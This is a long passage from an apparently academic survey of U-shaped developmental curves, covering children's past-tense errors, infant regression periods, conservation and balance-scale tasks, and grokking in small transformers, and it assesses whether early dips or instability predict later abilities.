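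The drop looks much larger in experiments. Marchman (1988), in *Rules and Regularities in the Acquisition of the English Past Tense*, showed pictures to 38 children aged between 3 years 9 months and 9 years 8 months, and asked them to finish a story about what happened yesterday. The test used 52 verbs, 40 of them irregular. Five-year-olds did worst, with errors on about a third of the verbs. In an experiment by Stan Kuczaj, error rates were 29% at ages three to four, 49% at five to six and 1% at seven to eight. Marcus and colleagues think such tests exaggerate the problem, because the experimenter has just said the base form ("This is a girl who knows how to swing"), which makes "swinged" more likely. Abe's conversations support this, since an adult had used the base form beforehand in 10.4% of the cases where he made an error, but in only 4.4% of those where he got the same verbs right.

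Whether Abe's performance falls depends on how one scores unmarked verbs. At two and a half, he failed to mark the past in 41% of the irregular verbs that needed it. From his third birthday on, he always marked it, but used the wrong form between 4% and 45% of the time. If unmarked verbs count as errors, his score starts below 60%, is about as low in his worst later sample, and is higher in the rest, so most of the U-shape disappears. Marcus and colleagues exclude unmarked verbs to separate knowing that the past needs marking from knowing how to mark it. That is reasonable for their purpose, but someone who scored only whether the child got the verb right might never notice a dip.

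### What the first errors announce

A child who starts saying "goed" may have learned the rule "add -ed". *Overregularization in language acquisition* proposes that children, like adults, first search memory for an irregular form. Finding "went" blocks the rule, but if they can't retrieve it, they apply the rule and say "goed". A younger child who doesn't yet treat marking the past tense as compulsory can instead say "go" when memory fails.

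On this account, a child's score can fall because their grammar has improved, even if their memory for "went" has not got worse. Suppose that memory fails 4% of the time throughout. A child who looks for a past form on only 10% of the occasions that call for one will say "goed" on 0.4% of them, too rarely to appear in most recordings. Once the same child looks every time, the rate rises to 4%.

The timing of the children's first errors fits this explanation. Adam made his first error at two years and eleven months. Shortly after that age, he met a strict criterion for marking irregular past tenses, which was to mark them in 90% of the places that require it over six successive hours of recording. Sarah met the criterion at about the same age, a month after her first error. Eve made her first error at one year and eight months, when she was marking 85% of her irregular past tenses. Marcus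 also compared how often the three children marked regular verbs before and during the period of errors. The rate rose from 8% to 73% for Adam, from 44% to 85% for Sarah and from 11% to 66% for Eve.

The dip therefore gives almost no advance warning of the rule. Ordinary progress would have been a better clue. Adam's recordings contain 31 correct regular past tenses, beginning seven months before his first error. Sarah's contain 12, beginning five months before, and Eve's contain two, beginning three months before. Children may memorise forms like "walked" one at a time, so these don't prove that a child has the rule, but they are an earlier sign than "goed" that the child is learning the past tense. For Naomi and April, however, the first error came a few days before the first correct regular form in the recordings.

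The errors do come before full mastery of the irregular verbs, but mastery takes years and has no clear onset. Marcus reports an error rate of 4.2% for preschoolers, 2.5% for first-graders and 1% for fourth-graders. Adults still make the error about once in 25,000 opportunities. The date of a child's first "goed" doesn't help predict when the rate will reach any of these levels.

### Heavy errors on single verbs

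In *More overregularizations after all* (2000), Maratsos argued that the low averages conceal periods in which errors on particular verbs are common. An average over all uses gives most weight to the verbs that children say most often, which are also the ones they master soonest. For one child, Abe, the verb "say" accounts for 280 recorded past tenses, with an error rate of 1%. His 40 rarest verbs, each with fewer than ten recorded uses, total 152 past tenses, of which 89 (59%) are errors. Another child, Adam, has an overall error rate of 3.6% by Maratsos's count, but 54% on verbs with fewer than ten uses.

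Maratsos proposes that a child who has learned both the past-tense rule and the word "saw" accepts "seed" and "saw" as alternatives for a while. The child drops "seed" only after hearing "saw" many times and never hearing "seed". Recordings could easily miss this period. If a child needs 100 uses of the verb to settle on "saw", and uses it 50 times a week, the period lasts two weeks. Adam's recordings captured about a fiftieth of his speech, so they would contain only about two of those 100 uses.

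Denser recordings partly support Maratsos. *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English* (Maslen, Theakston and colleagues, 2004) used 330 hours of conversation that a mother recorded with her son, Brian, between his second and fourth birthdays. For the first 14 months, the recordings captured 8 to 10% of everything he said. His overall error rate was 7.8%, well above the median but far below Abe's. However, his weekly rate ranged from zero to 43.5%, peaking just before he turned three.

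Brian's use of "go" shows the clearest dip in the data. He first said "went" at two years and three months, and the recordings contain 21 correct uses and no errors before he was two years and ten months old. He then made eleven errors in under two months. In the worst week he got three out of four wrong, which is a large drop, but the sample is tiny. After that he made no more errors on this verb.

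Brian began making errors with "come" and "drive" in the same week as with "go". The errors with "come" went on for nearly a year, and those with "drive" for at least eight months. Neither verb had clearly recovered when the recordings ended, nor had "eat", "fall", "fly" or "throw". "Go" was the only verb to recover from a period of frequent errors before Brian was four, though he presumably learned the others later. His accuracy on "go", "come" and "drive" therefore dropped at the same time, through the same kind of error, but recovered at very different times. How often his mother used each form explains some of this difference, since she said "went" twice as often as "came". But Maslen and colleagues note that "come" had more errors, for longer, than its frequency would predict.

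Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman described a finer pattern, in which children switch back and forth between the correct and regularized forms of individual verbs, at a different pace for each verb. Marcus and colleagues objected that getting a verb right once and then wrong once doesn't show a U-shaped curve. A series of coin flips contains many such sequences. To show that a child's accuracy on one verb dipped, a researcher needs many recorded uses of that verb before, during and after the errors, and few recordings contain enough.

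### Networks that learn the past tense

In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a neural network to turn the sounds of a verb's base form into the sounds of its past tense. Although the network had no explicit rule and no separate memory for exceptions, it got irregular verbs right at first, then gave them regular endings, then got them right again. This meant that children's similar errors were no longer proof of a mental rule.

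Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the training schedule had produced the curve. Rumelhart and McClelland had started with a few very common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added many regular ones all at once. From then on, about 80% of the training examples were regular, so about 80% of the adjustments made -ed endings more likely. Irregular verbs share sounds, and therefore network connections, with regular ones, so their past tenses also shifted towards -ed. The network began to recover immediately, as further training strengthened the connections specific to each irregular verb.

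Children don't experience such a flood of regular verbs. Of the verbs that adults used when talking to Adam, 26% were regular both before and after his errors began. For Sarah the figure was 23% in both periods, and for Eve it fell from 26% to 22%. Marcus and colleagues also estimated how many regular verbs the children themselves knew. By the simplest method, which counts every verb a child has used so far, all three children's regular vocabularies grew faster before the errors than during them. By a second method, the regular share of Adam's verbs rose faster once the errors had begun, which was that method's only result in the network's favour.

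Maslen and colleagues reopened the question by studying Brian's plurals, and they conclude that the number of regular words a child knows does help to set off the errors, as a network model would predict. English has regular plurals ("dogs") and irregular ones ("feet"), and children say "foots" much as they say "goed". Brian's plural errors started at two years and two months, and the recordings from that month contain 35 different regular plurals and no regular past tenses. His past-tense errors started three months later. The evidence comes from one child, though, and a child who learns rules could also learn the plural rule first.

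Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, revisited the dispute with a modern network of a type developed for machine translation. They took 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular, set some aside for testing, and kept the training data the same throughout. The network learned nearly all the verbs it trained on. On irregular verbs it had never seen, all its mistakes were overregularizations, such as "throwed".

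With constant data, Kirov and Cotterell saw no clear overall U-shape. Some individual verbs did switch back and forth, as Plunkett and Marchman had predicted. For "cling", the network produced "clinged" on the fifth pass through the training data, "clung" on the 11th, "clinged" on the 14th, "clung" on the 18th, "clinged" on the 21st and "clung" on the 28th. It was right for good only after the 40th pass. The recovery on the 18th pass therefore did not mark the start of a lasting ability. Kirov and Cotterell add that the switching was not consistent across irregular verbs.

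The two network studies suggest that two kinds of dip have different causes. In the 1986 network, scores on irregular verbs fell together because the researchers had changed the training data. In the 2018 network, scores on individual verbs rose and fell even though the data stayed the same. Someone who saw only the 1986 network's scores might have mistaken the drop for a sign that the network was reorganising internally.

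### Other tasks and other causes

Robert Siegler, who devised the rules for the balance scale, distinguished three ways in which a child's performance can fall and recover, each with well-known examples. As Pauls and colleagues summarise them, the child may adopt a more systematic but still incomplete strategy, a new strategy may leave little attention for the task, or two abilities may improve at different speeds.

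One of the oldest examples of an incomplete strategy comes from a task in which children choose between two rows of sweets. Bever (1982), in *Regressions in Mental Development*, recalls finding it with Jacques Mehler in 1966. The experimenter showed a child two rows, one with more sweets than the other, then rearranged them so that the row with fewer sweets was longer, and let the child choose a row to eat. Two-year-olds chose almost perfectly, and six-year-olds also solved the problem. Four-year-olds systematically picked the longer row, so they did worse than if they had guessed. Bever and Mehler didn't believe the result at first, so they had their assistant run a new experiment without telling her the first result. They got the same pattern.

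They concluded that four-year-olds use a shortcut, assuming that whatever looks bigger has more, and that six-year-olds succeed because they have mastered whole numbers. If so, the shortcut came before the mature ability but was not an early version of it. The low scores reflected a preference for length, and studying that preference more closely would not have revealed a half-formed ability to count.

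In Annette Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder's 1974 study, children tried to balance blocks, some with a hidden weight at one end, on a narrow bar. Children of four or five often managed by feel, shifting a block until it stayed up. Children of about six or seven tended to place every block at its midpoint, and when a weighted one fell, many said it couldn't be balanced. By eight or nine, children allowed for the uneven weight. The midpoint theory is right for ordinary blocks, and the older children refined it, whereas Bever's six-year-olds had replaced their shortcut. Of these studies, this one best supports the idea that a dip can be an early form of the ability that follows. But the failure shows only that the child has a theory, not when the child will correct it.

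Nicole McNeil reported in 2007 that nine-year-olds did worse than seven-year-olds on equations such as 7 + 4 + 5 = 7 + __, and that performance improved again by age eleven. The answer is 9, but many children write 16, the sum of everything before the equals sign, or 23, the sum of all the numbers. McNeil attributes the drop to years of practice on sums in which the answer comes straight after the equals sign, which taught children to expect that layout. Such a drop is evidence of what children have been practising, and could occur even if they never came to understand equations.

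Word learning is an example of overload. Christine Stager and Janet Werker showed infants an object while playing a made-up word such as "bih". When the infants lost interest, the experimenters changed the word to "dih". Eight-month-olds looked longer, a sign that they had noticed. Fourteen-month-olds did not, although they could tell the two sounds apart when there was no object to name, and they noticed a switch between very different words. In a later study, 17-month-olds succeeded with the similar words. Stager and Werker suggested that the youngest infants were only listening to sounds, while the 14-month-olds were trying to learn what the word meant and had no attention left for a single consonant. As with "goed", performance falls when the new ability appears, in this case linking words to things. The fall comes about three months, on average, before infants can learn similar words,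 but each age group consisted of different infants, so these results can't establish whether an infant who dips earlier also recovers earlier.

Newborns make stepping movements when an adult holds them upright, but the movements disappear for much of the first year before returning. Esther Thelen and Beverly Ulrich traced most of the loss to weight, since babies' legs grow heavy faster than they grow strong. As Pauls and colleagues recount, infants who had stopped stepping began again when researchers put them in water, which took the load off their legs, so they had never lost the ability. Measuring the strength and weight of a baby's legs might therefore help a parent predict when stepping will return much better than counting steps would. The same kind of test can be used more widely to distinguish a lost ability from one that something else is holding back.

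### Whether the curves have a common cause

In 2004, a special issue of the *Journal of Cognition and Development* collected several such curves. In one article, five-month-old infants reached correctly for a toy after it moved to a new hiding place, while older infants kept reaching for the original place. In another, 18-month-olds learned arbitrary gestures as names for things, 26-month-olds had difficulty, and older children managed again. A third article reported a U-shaped curve in how infants process upside-down faces and an N-shaped curve for upright faces, with performance rising, falling and rising again.

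In *U-Shaped Functions*, a commentary on these articles, Marcovitch and Lewkowicz (2004) argued that regressions are the hallmark of development rather than an artefact. A child's senses, movements and thinking develop at different rates and have to combine in new ways, and the child may be disorganised for a time before they do. They compared this to a tadpole that has sprouted legs and moves clumsily until it becomes a frog. They also argued that evolution favours a capacity to reorganise, which would make temporary setbacks a normal part of growing up.

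If dips are a sign of reorganisation, a dip in an unfamiliar task would be some reason to expect a new ability. But the idea of reorganisation is loose enough to fit almost any fall and recovery, and it doesn't specify how deep a dip should be, how long it should last or which abilities it should leave unaffected. The cases also point to different causes. Stepping came back as soon as the infants were in water, with no time for anything to reorganise. The nine-year-olds did worse because they had too much practice with one kind of sum. Siegler's three mechanisms fit this variety better than a single one does. An observer therefore has to work out why a score is falling before predicting what comes next, and in these studies the cause became clear only through further experiments.

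Researchers also chose these examples by their outcome, which is the problem Boettiger and Hastings demonstrated with simulated collapses. Bever's book is about behaviours that appear early, disappear and later reappear, so a skill that never returned would not have qualified.

Test design also removes dips from the record. Pauls and colleagues point out that developers of developmental tests expect every question to get easier with age. When scores on a question fall between two ages, the developers usually discard the question or attribute the fall to faulty method. Dips are therefore probably more common than published curves show, but nobody knows how many of the unreported ones came before an improvement.

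The past tense can't fill this gap, despite its thousands of examples, because practically every English-speaking child ends up saying "went". There are no children in whom "goed" was a false alarm. The closest thing to a failed recovery comes from the history of English. Marcus and colleagues cite a study by Joan Bybee of 33 verbs that were irregular in Old English and are still in use. Fifteen are still irregular, while the other 18 switched to the -ed form and never switched back.

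## Attempts to predict a child's next ability from instability

Frans Plooij and Hedwig van de Rijt-Plooij proposed that babies go through short difficult periods at predictable ages, and that each period signals a coming step in their mental development. This is the closest that research on children has come to a forecast based on setbacks, and other researchers could check it because it named the ages in advance. *Regression Periods in Human Infancy* (Heimann, 2003) traces the idea to the pair's earlier work with free-ranging chimpanzees. Before each sharp drop in contact with its mother, a young chimpanzee went back to staying close to her for a while.

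### Ten difficult periods

In 1992 Plooij and van de Rijt-Plooij reported on 15 mothers who filled in a weekly questionnaire about their babies. De Weerth and van Geert explain in *Transitions and variability in infant behaviour* that a week counted as a regression if the mother reported both more crying or fussing and more body contact. Once the baby was two months old, the mother also had to report at least one other problem, such as less sleep, a smaller appetite or fear of other people.

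The regressions clustered around weeks 5, 8, 12, 17, 26, 36, 44, 52, 62 and 73. In some weeks 80 to 100% of the mothers reported a regression, and in others none did. Findings from monthly visits to two of the homes matched the questionnaires.

A clingy baby hasn't necessarily got worse at any task, so these regressions are not quite dips in performance. The forecast is also vague about what comes next. In Heimann's volume, Ashley Woolmore and John Richer write that, according to the theory, a baby can understand something new by the end of each period, but the resulting skills may take longer to appear. Without a date for the new ability, nobody can calculate a hit rate or a lead time. Most of the follow-up research tested only whether different babies have their difficult weeks at the same ages.

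### Four infants observed every week

De Weerth and van Geert visited four infants every week until they were 15 months old. Each visit lasted until de Weerth had recorded three hours of body contact, crying, fretting and smiling, and the mothers filled in a questionnaire much like the original one. The researchers then compared the records with the timetable in several ways, such as checking where the largest peaks fell and whether crying and contact were higher on average in the predicted weeks.

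None of the methods showed a match. All four infants had difficult weeks, and the mothers' reports agreed with the observations, but the weeks differed from infant to infant. Four infants are too few to show how common a timetable is, but they were enough to test the 1992 claim, because at least 80% of the babies in that study had been difficult in the same weeks.

The test was also lenient. De Weerth and van Geert counted 29 of the roughly 63 weeks they observed as predicted, so a peak on a random date had a 46% chance of matching. Allowing an error of one week either way would have raised the chance to 78%. The mothers had also received a parenting book by Plooij and van de Rijt-Plooij that gives the ages of the difficult periods. This should have biased the mothers towards the timetable, but their questionnaire answers didn't match it either.

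De Weerth and van Geert also asked whether infants have good and bad weeks. They observed a fifth infant, aged about one year, three times a week for four weeks. The number of times she cried differed by 4.67 on average between days of the same week, but by only 1.00 between the averages of different weeks. Some of this gap is expected, because an average of three days varies less than a single day. If the week made no difference, the weekly averages would differ by about 58% as much as the days do (one divided by the square root of three). The figure was 21% for the number of times she cried, 42% for body contact and 38% for fretting. It was 64% for time spent crying and 83% for smiling, but in such a short record these higher figures are at most weak evidence of good and bad weeks.

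De Weerth and van Geert split each of the other four infants' records into odd and even weeks and compared the trends. Up to the age of ten months, the two halves differed significantly in crying and in some of the other behaviours. Because of this variability, two researchers visiting the same baby, one in odd weeks and the other in even weeks, could have drawn different conclusions about its development.

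Plooij had led this project, but he disagreed with the analysis and withdrew his name from the paper. He and van de Rijt-Plooij published their own reading of the records in Heimann's volume and argued that the families were unsuitable. Two of the mothers kept rigid feeding and sleep schedules and left their babies in a playpen for hours. A third was depressed, and the fourth began looking after two other children when her son was 34 weeks old. The families in the 1992 study had passed a strict selection that ruled out such problems. The rigid schedules are a fair objection to using body contact as a measure, because a mother who follows one doesn't pick up her baby whenever it cries.

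The reanalysis is less convincing. For the boy whose mother looked after other children, eight of the nine main peaks in body contact fell within the predicted periods. The ranges that Swedish researchers took from the 1992 study for these periods cover about 60% of the first 15 months, so randomly timed peaks would match at least this well about 7% of the time. The chance that at least one of four infants would have such a match is about 25%. For the other three infants, Plooij and van de Rijt-Plooij accepted different signs at different ages, including dips in body contact, peaks in crying and peaks in smiling, and most records could be made to fit with that much freedom. In one girl's record, for example, they counted dips in smiling as signs of regression up to about 35 weeks and peaks in smiling from about 50 weeks.

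### Replications in Sweden, Catalonia and England

Three other teams looked for the timetable as part of a joint European project, using the criteria from the 1992 study. Heimann concludes that their results provide good support for up to ten regression periods, but calls the evidence far from final. The numbers in the three chapters provide weaker support than Heimann concludes.

In Sweden, Lisbeth Lindahl, Heimann and Eva Ullstadius followed 17 infants to the age of 15 months. They counted a predicted period as supported if at least 60% of the infants had at least one regression during it. Three of the nine periods met this threshold, but they were also the three longest, and an infant is more likely to have a regression in seven weeks than in two. The last column below shows how many infants would have had at least one regression if the weekly risk had always been 19%, the average outside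 the predicted periods.

| Predicted weeks | Length in weeks | Infants with a regression | Expected at a constant 19% a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 2 | 54% | 34% |
| 7–9 | 3 | 29% | 47% |
| 11–12 | 2 | 50% | 34% |
| 14–19 | 6 | at least 70% | 72% |
| 22–26 | 5 | 53% | 65% |
| 32–37 | 6 | at least 80% | 72% |
| 40–46 | 7 | at least 80% | 77% |
| 49–52 | 4 | 44% | 57% |
| 61–64 | 4 | 36% | 57% |

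The expected figures are somewhat too high because they were calculated as if each week were independent, but a regression lasted 1.6 weeks on average. A direct comparison, which avoids this problem, found that 20% of the infants had a regression in an average predicted week, against 19% in the other weeks. 55% of regressions began or fell within the predicted periods, which is no better than randomly chosen dates would do.

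Lindahl and colleagues also picked out the periods in which the most infants had regressions, regardless of the timetable. In the five strongest periods, 29% of the infants had a regression in an average week, compared with 16% at other times, and the difference was highly significant. But the researchers chose these periods because the figures were high, so they would have found a difference even if the regressions were random.

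Marta Sadurní and Carlos Rostan's Catalan study came closest to the original. Regressions peaked at eight ages between week 5 and week 52, all within about a week of the Dutch peaks. However, the 18 babies took part in overlapping groups of five, each followed for about five months, so the peaks around weeks 5, 8, 35 and 52 rest on five babies each. At five of the eight peaks, only 40 to 62% of the babies observed were regressing, as few as two babies in a group of five, while the figure at every Dutch peak was at least 80%.

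Woolmore and Richer's English study was the best protected against wishful thinking. They interviewed 30 mothers by telephone every week about 31 infants aged 12 to 26 weeks. The interviewer recorded each baby's age from birth, but the theory uses age from the due date, so he didn't know which weeks its predictions were for. Only two of the mothers had heard of the theory.

The interviews also showed that illness was a common cause of false alarms. Babies met the criteria for a regression in 55% of the weeks in which they were ill, compared with 35% of other weeks. After Woolmore and Richer reclassified the weeks of illness, regressions peaked at weeks 12, 14, 16, 20 and 24, but only the peaks at weeks 12 and 24 were statistically significant. When researchers test 15 weeks at the 5% level, at least two will appear significant by chance about 17% of the time.

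Woolmore and Richer then noticed that five infants had a similar pattern of peaks, but a week early or late. They shifted those records by a week, which strengthened the results. They had reason to doubt the original ages, because due dates are uncertain and they had rounded ages to whole weeks. But moving records so that their peaks line up makes the combined peaks taller even if no timetable exists. The significant results also disappeared when they added 15 infants whose mothers had postnatal depression. If the pattern shows up only in selected families, after corrections for illness and age, it is of little use for predicting any one baby's next ability.

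In a later study of 18 Catalan infants, Sadurní, Pérez Burriel and Plooij examined how difficult periods relate in time to developmental steps, which matters most for a forecast. The timetable has eight difficult periods between weeks 5 and 52, three to ten weeks apart, so a skill that appeared on a random date in that time would come, on average, just under four weeks after the most recent difficult period. Finding that new skills tend to follow regressions is therefore weak evidence that regressions predict them. A stronger test would be whether babies who have a difficult period at a later age than usual also reach the next step late.

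### Mixed signals in children's answers

Breckinridge Church, Michelle Perry, Martha Alibali and Susan Goldin-Meadow also looked for instability in how older children solve problems, by studying children whose gestures disagree with their words. A child asked about 7 + 4 + 5 = 7 + __ might say that she added up all the numbers while her hands mark off the two sides of the equals sign separately. Adolph and Robinson (2011), in *Sampling Development*, describe this as a brief state between not understanding and understanding, in which children are most likely to benefit from instruction.

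As a sign of change, a mismatch between gesture and speech has two advantages over a falling score. It can appear while every spoken answer is still wrong, so a test that marked only the answers would miss it. Children who get the same problems wrong but whose gestures match their words also provide a natural comparison group. If the mismatching children learn more from the same lesson, the mismatch predicts learning that their scores didn't. However, it predicts only who will learn when taught, not when a child would learn without a lesson.

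In a study published in 1989, Robert Siegler and Eric Jenkins gave four- and five-year-olds simple addition problems over 11 weeks and looked for signs that come just before a discovery. Most of the children discovered that they could start from the larger number and count on, solving 2 + 5 by counting "5, 6, 7". Their answers were often slow and halting just before the discovery, which gives an observer only a few problems' warning. Small children are also slow and halting for many other reasons, such as tiredness, so the sign's value depends on how often it appears without a discovery following.

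A study of how children understand false beliefs lets us estimate this for a different sign. Science News' *Learning curve not so smooth* reports that Sara Baker and colleagues tested 52 children between the ages of three and five, seeing each child every two to six weeks for roughly one to two years. In one test, someone moves a ball from a basket to a toy box while a friend is away, and the child has to say where the friend will look for it. Children who understand that people can be wrong say the basket.

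Nine of the children passed their first three tests. The other 43 fell into these groups:

| Pattern | Children |
|---|---|
| Sudden change from failing to passing | 5 |
| Uneven improvement | 22 |
| Passing sometimes and failing sometimes throughout | 10 |
| Failing with no improvement | 4 |
| Inconclusive | 2 |

A rule that predicts improvement whenever a child switches between passing and failing would have identified at most 22 of the 27 children who improved (81%), missing the five who changed suddenly. It would also have predicted improvement for 10 of the 14 who clearly didn't improve (71%), so it hardly separates the two groups. Some of those ten may have improved after the study ended. But some of the 22 uneven improvers had not mastered the task, since one pattern counted as improvement was a rise from a 12% to a 50% chance of passing.

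Children may also switch between passing and failing for simpler reasons than a change in understanding. A child who guesses between the basket and the box will pass about half the time. Baker and colleagues also alternated this test with another, in which children saw that a crayon box held a sock and had to say what someone else would expect to find inside. A child who could do only one of the two tests would have appeared to switch. Adolph and Robinson also warn that children who take such a test repeatedly may learn the right response or get bored.

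### Tests for a tipping point

Psychologists who model a new ability as a jump between two stable states (the cusp model) have looked for more specific signs. A common example is conservation, the understanding that pouring a drink into a narrower glass doesn't change the amount. *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* (van der Maas and Molenaar, 1995) describes a task in which a child says whether the new glass holds more, less or the same amount. Very young children score at chance. Four- to six-year-olds score below chance because they systematically choose the glass with the higher level, and older children score above chance.

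Children score below chance on this task before they succeed at it, but they can do so for years, so the low scores are a poor guide to when a child will succeed. The two researchers also expect that making the task more misleading can make a child who had been succeeding suddenly regress. The test would have caused that drop, so it would not be a sign of a new ability.

Besides more variable answers near a jump, the model predicts that scores will form two clusters with few children in between, and that individual children will move suddenly from one to the other. It also predicts hysteresis, meaning that the point at which a child switches depends on the direction of change. If the experimenter gradually makes the problems easier and then harder again, the child should keep the better strategy for a while even after the problems become harder than they were when it first appeared.

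Bettina Hosenfeld and colleagues tested 80 children in eight sessions on analogies, in which a child has to work out how two shapes are related and apply the same relation to a third. They reported that children whose performance jumped temporarily became less consistent and slower to answer around that time. This is the sign most relevant to a warning, since critical slowing down should begin before a jump. However, eight sessions allow at most seven measurements before any child's jump, and often far fewer, so it is hard to tell whether inconsistency and response times rose well before the jump or only with it.

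Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas tested 302 children on the balance scale and found four of the five signs they looked for of a jump from Rule I (compare the weights) to Rule II (use distance when the weights are equal). Both rules give the same answers on conflict problems, so the jump involves no dip in performance on them. Rule II is also only a step towards the correct method.

Three signs that a jump exists cannot predict when a child who has not yet changed will do so. Researchers can find two clusters of scores only by testing many children, including some who have already jumped. A sudden move from one cluster to the other is the onset itself. Hysteresis shows that a child has two strategies available under the same conditions, but researchers have to push the child across the boundary to find it. Greater variability and slower answers could come earlier, but their value as a warning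 depends on their false-alarm rate.

### Daily records of infants learning to move

All of these studies depend on how often researchers observe the children. In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (2008), Adolph, Robinson and colleagues had parents of 11 infants record daily which of 32 motor skills, such as sitting, crawling and standing, their child had performed. This produced 261 usable records, each covering one skill in one child.

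Only 16% of the records show a skill that appeared one day and stayed. In the other 84%, the skill came and went between 3 and 72 times, with an average of 13. One infant switched between standing and not standing 21 times over several weeks. Adolph and colleagues suggest that infants attempt skills at the limit of their abilities, so their best effort on a given day may or may not meet the criterion. If so, switching doesn't require reorganisation, because an ability that improves steadily, with some variation from day to day, will rise above and fall below a fixed criterion several times before it stays above it.

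Almost all the records (94%) eventually reached a stable pattern of daily performance. This does not show that switching predicts success, because someone who ignored the switching and predicted success for every record would have been right 94% of the time. Switching is also not an early sign in the usual sense, because a child who stands on some days can already stand.

To find out what less frequent visits would have missed, Adolph and colleagues thinned the daily records to one observation every 2 to 31 days. They filled each gap by assuming that nothing had changed since the last observation. As Adolph and Robinson report, looking every other day was enough to reduce the share of switches detected to 57%. At longer intervals, the average number of switches per record and the share of variable records that looked like a single step changed as follows:

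| Interval between observations | Average switches per record | Variable records that look like one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 11.7 | 0% |
| 1 week | 2.5 | 51% |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 91% |

With observations every two weeks, the infant who switched 21 times looked the same as one who stood up one day and every day afterwards. This casts doubt on some of the sudden changes in other studies. The five children who suddenly understood false beliefs took a test only every two to six weeks, so some of them may have wavered between tests.

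Adolph and Robinson recommend daily records where possible, or at least more frequent ones once a behaviour becomes variable. With the second approach, researchers have to notice the variability before they know to look more often. AI developers face the same problem when they decide how often to save a checkpoint.

Infrequent observations also shift the date of onset. Adolph and colleagues calculated this date with a running total, which on day t is

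A(t) = E(t) + 0.8 × A(t − 1),

where E(t) is 1 if the child performed the skill that day and 0 if not. Daily performance pushes the total towards 5. A skill counted as stable once the total reached 3.75, which takes seven days in a row from a standing start, and the onset was the day on which that rise began. The average error in this date was 6 days with weekly observations and 15 days with observations every 30 days. The largest error was 109 days.

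When onset dates were based on 30-day intervals, 59% were too late. A late onset date exaggerates how far in advance any earlier sign appeared. A researcher who noticed a baby's fussy week on the day it began, but checked for new skills only once a month, would therefore tend to overestimate the lead time.

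## Experiments on small networks

Small neural networks avoid some of the problems of studying children. Researchers can save checkpoints as often as they like, train the same network many times from different random starting weights, examine its internal workings, and create conditions in which it never acquires the ability being studied.

### Grokking on modular arithmetic

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported grokking, a long-delayed success on unseen examples. The experiments used tables of modular arithmetic. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 96 + 3 = 2. A small transformer (the type of network behind language models) was trained on part of a table and had to fill in the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, so it had to learn even that 5 comes after 4. When trained on half of the division table, the network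 got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of learning until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only after nearly a million.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens in between, using addition modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it began to succeed on the rest after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The finished network turned out to place each number on a circle and to add by rotating. At frequency k, a number a corresponds to the angle 2πka/113. The network combines the sines and cosines of the angles for a and b, and gives each possible answer c a score of

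cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, so the network used five (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). For 100 + 20, the right answer is 7 (120 − 113). If all five frequencies counted equally, 7 would score 5. The answer 8 would get 0.71 from the first frequency but negative scores from the other four, for a total of about −2.

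Training went through three phases. During memorization, the network stored the training examples without finding a pattern. During circuit formation, it gradually built the rotation method while still relying on the stored answers. The last phase, clean-up, depended on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless training keeps renewing it. Weight decay removed the stored answers because the rotation method had made them unnecessary. Accuracy on unseen examples jumped during clean-up, after the network had learned the method. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorized solution, which badly disrupts the general one until the two become competitive.

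Nanda and colleagues tracked this hidden progress by recalculating the loss twice, once with only the five key frequencies kept and once with only those five removed. Both measures changed smoothly before the jump. But the researchers knew which frequencies to use because they had analysed the finished network. Such measures typically depend on this kind of analysis, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Someone watching a network learn an unfamiliar skill wouldn't know what to measure.

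### What gets worse before the jump

The loss on unseen examples gets worse before the jump, while accuracy on them stays close to chance. In the division experiment, this loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then fell. An untrained network gives each of the 97 possible answers a probability of about 1%, so its loss is about 4.6. Once it has memorized its training examples, it also becomes confident on unseen ones, where it is usually wrong. If it gives the right answer a probability of one in a million, the loss on that question is 13.8.

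Accuracy has almost no room to fall, because chance is only about 1%. Power and colleagues describe accuracy as rising from chance level and report no dip below it, but there is some reason to expect a tiny one. If a network answers 5 + 8 with its stored answer to 5 + 9, it is certain to be wrong, because adding different numbers to 5 gives different results. A network that always did this would score 0%. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, date the end of memorization to the first step at which accuracy on unseen examples exceeds 0%. Taken literally, this means that accuracy is below chance until then. On half of an addition table modulo 97, a guesser would get about 48 of some 4,700 questions right, so a score of 20 would be strong evidence of a systematic error, though the dip would be too small to notice on a graph that runs from 0 to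 100%.

The start of the rise in loss is a poor warning because it coincides with memorization, whose timing is of little use for predicting the jump. In another of Power and colleagues' tasks, combining rearrangements of five objects, networks that trained on 25 to 30% of the table took 40 to 50% longer to generalize for each percentage point of data removed. Cutting the data from 30% to 25% would therefore make the jump take five to eight times as long to arrive. Memorization took 1,000 to 10,000 steps regardless of the amount of data, and tended to be slightly faster with less. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorized their examples but never generalized within the training budget, even with 95% of the table.

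The peak of the loss is more useful, but how much warning it gives depends on the definition of onset. In the division experiment, the loss peaked at about step 100,000, just as accuracy began to rise above chance. The peak therefore gave almost no warning if onset means better-than-chance accuracy, but roughly 900,000 steps of warning if it means near-perfect accuracy.

Some researchers dispute that a long plateau must contain hidden progress. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) trapped simple linear networks in a state where they had learned only one of two features. A trapped network stayed there for about 5,500 passes through the data, then abruptly learned the second feature. The same network starting from random weights needed about ten passes. They argue that random noise in training eventually pushes the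 network over a barrier, and that the waiting time grows exponentially with the batch size divided by the learning rate (the size of each training step). If the barrier multiplies the waiting time by about 150, halving the learning rate squares that factor to about 22,000.

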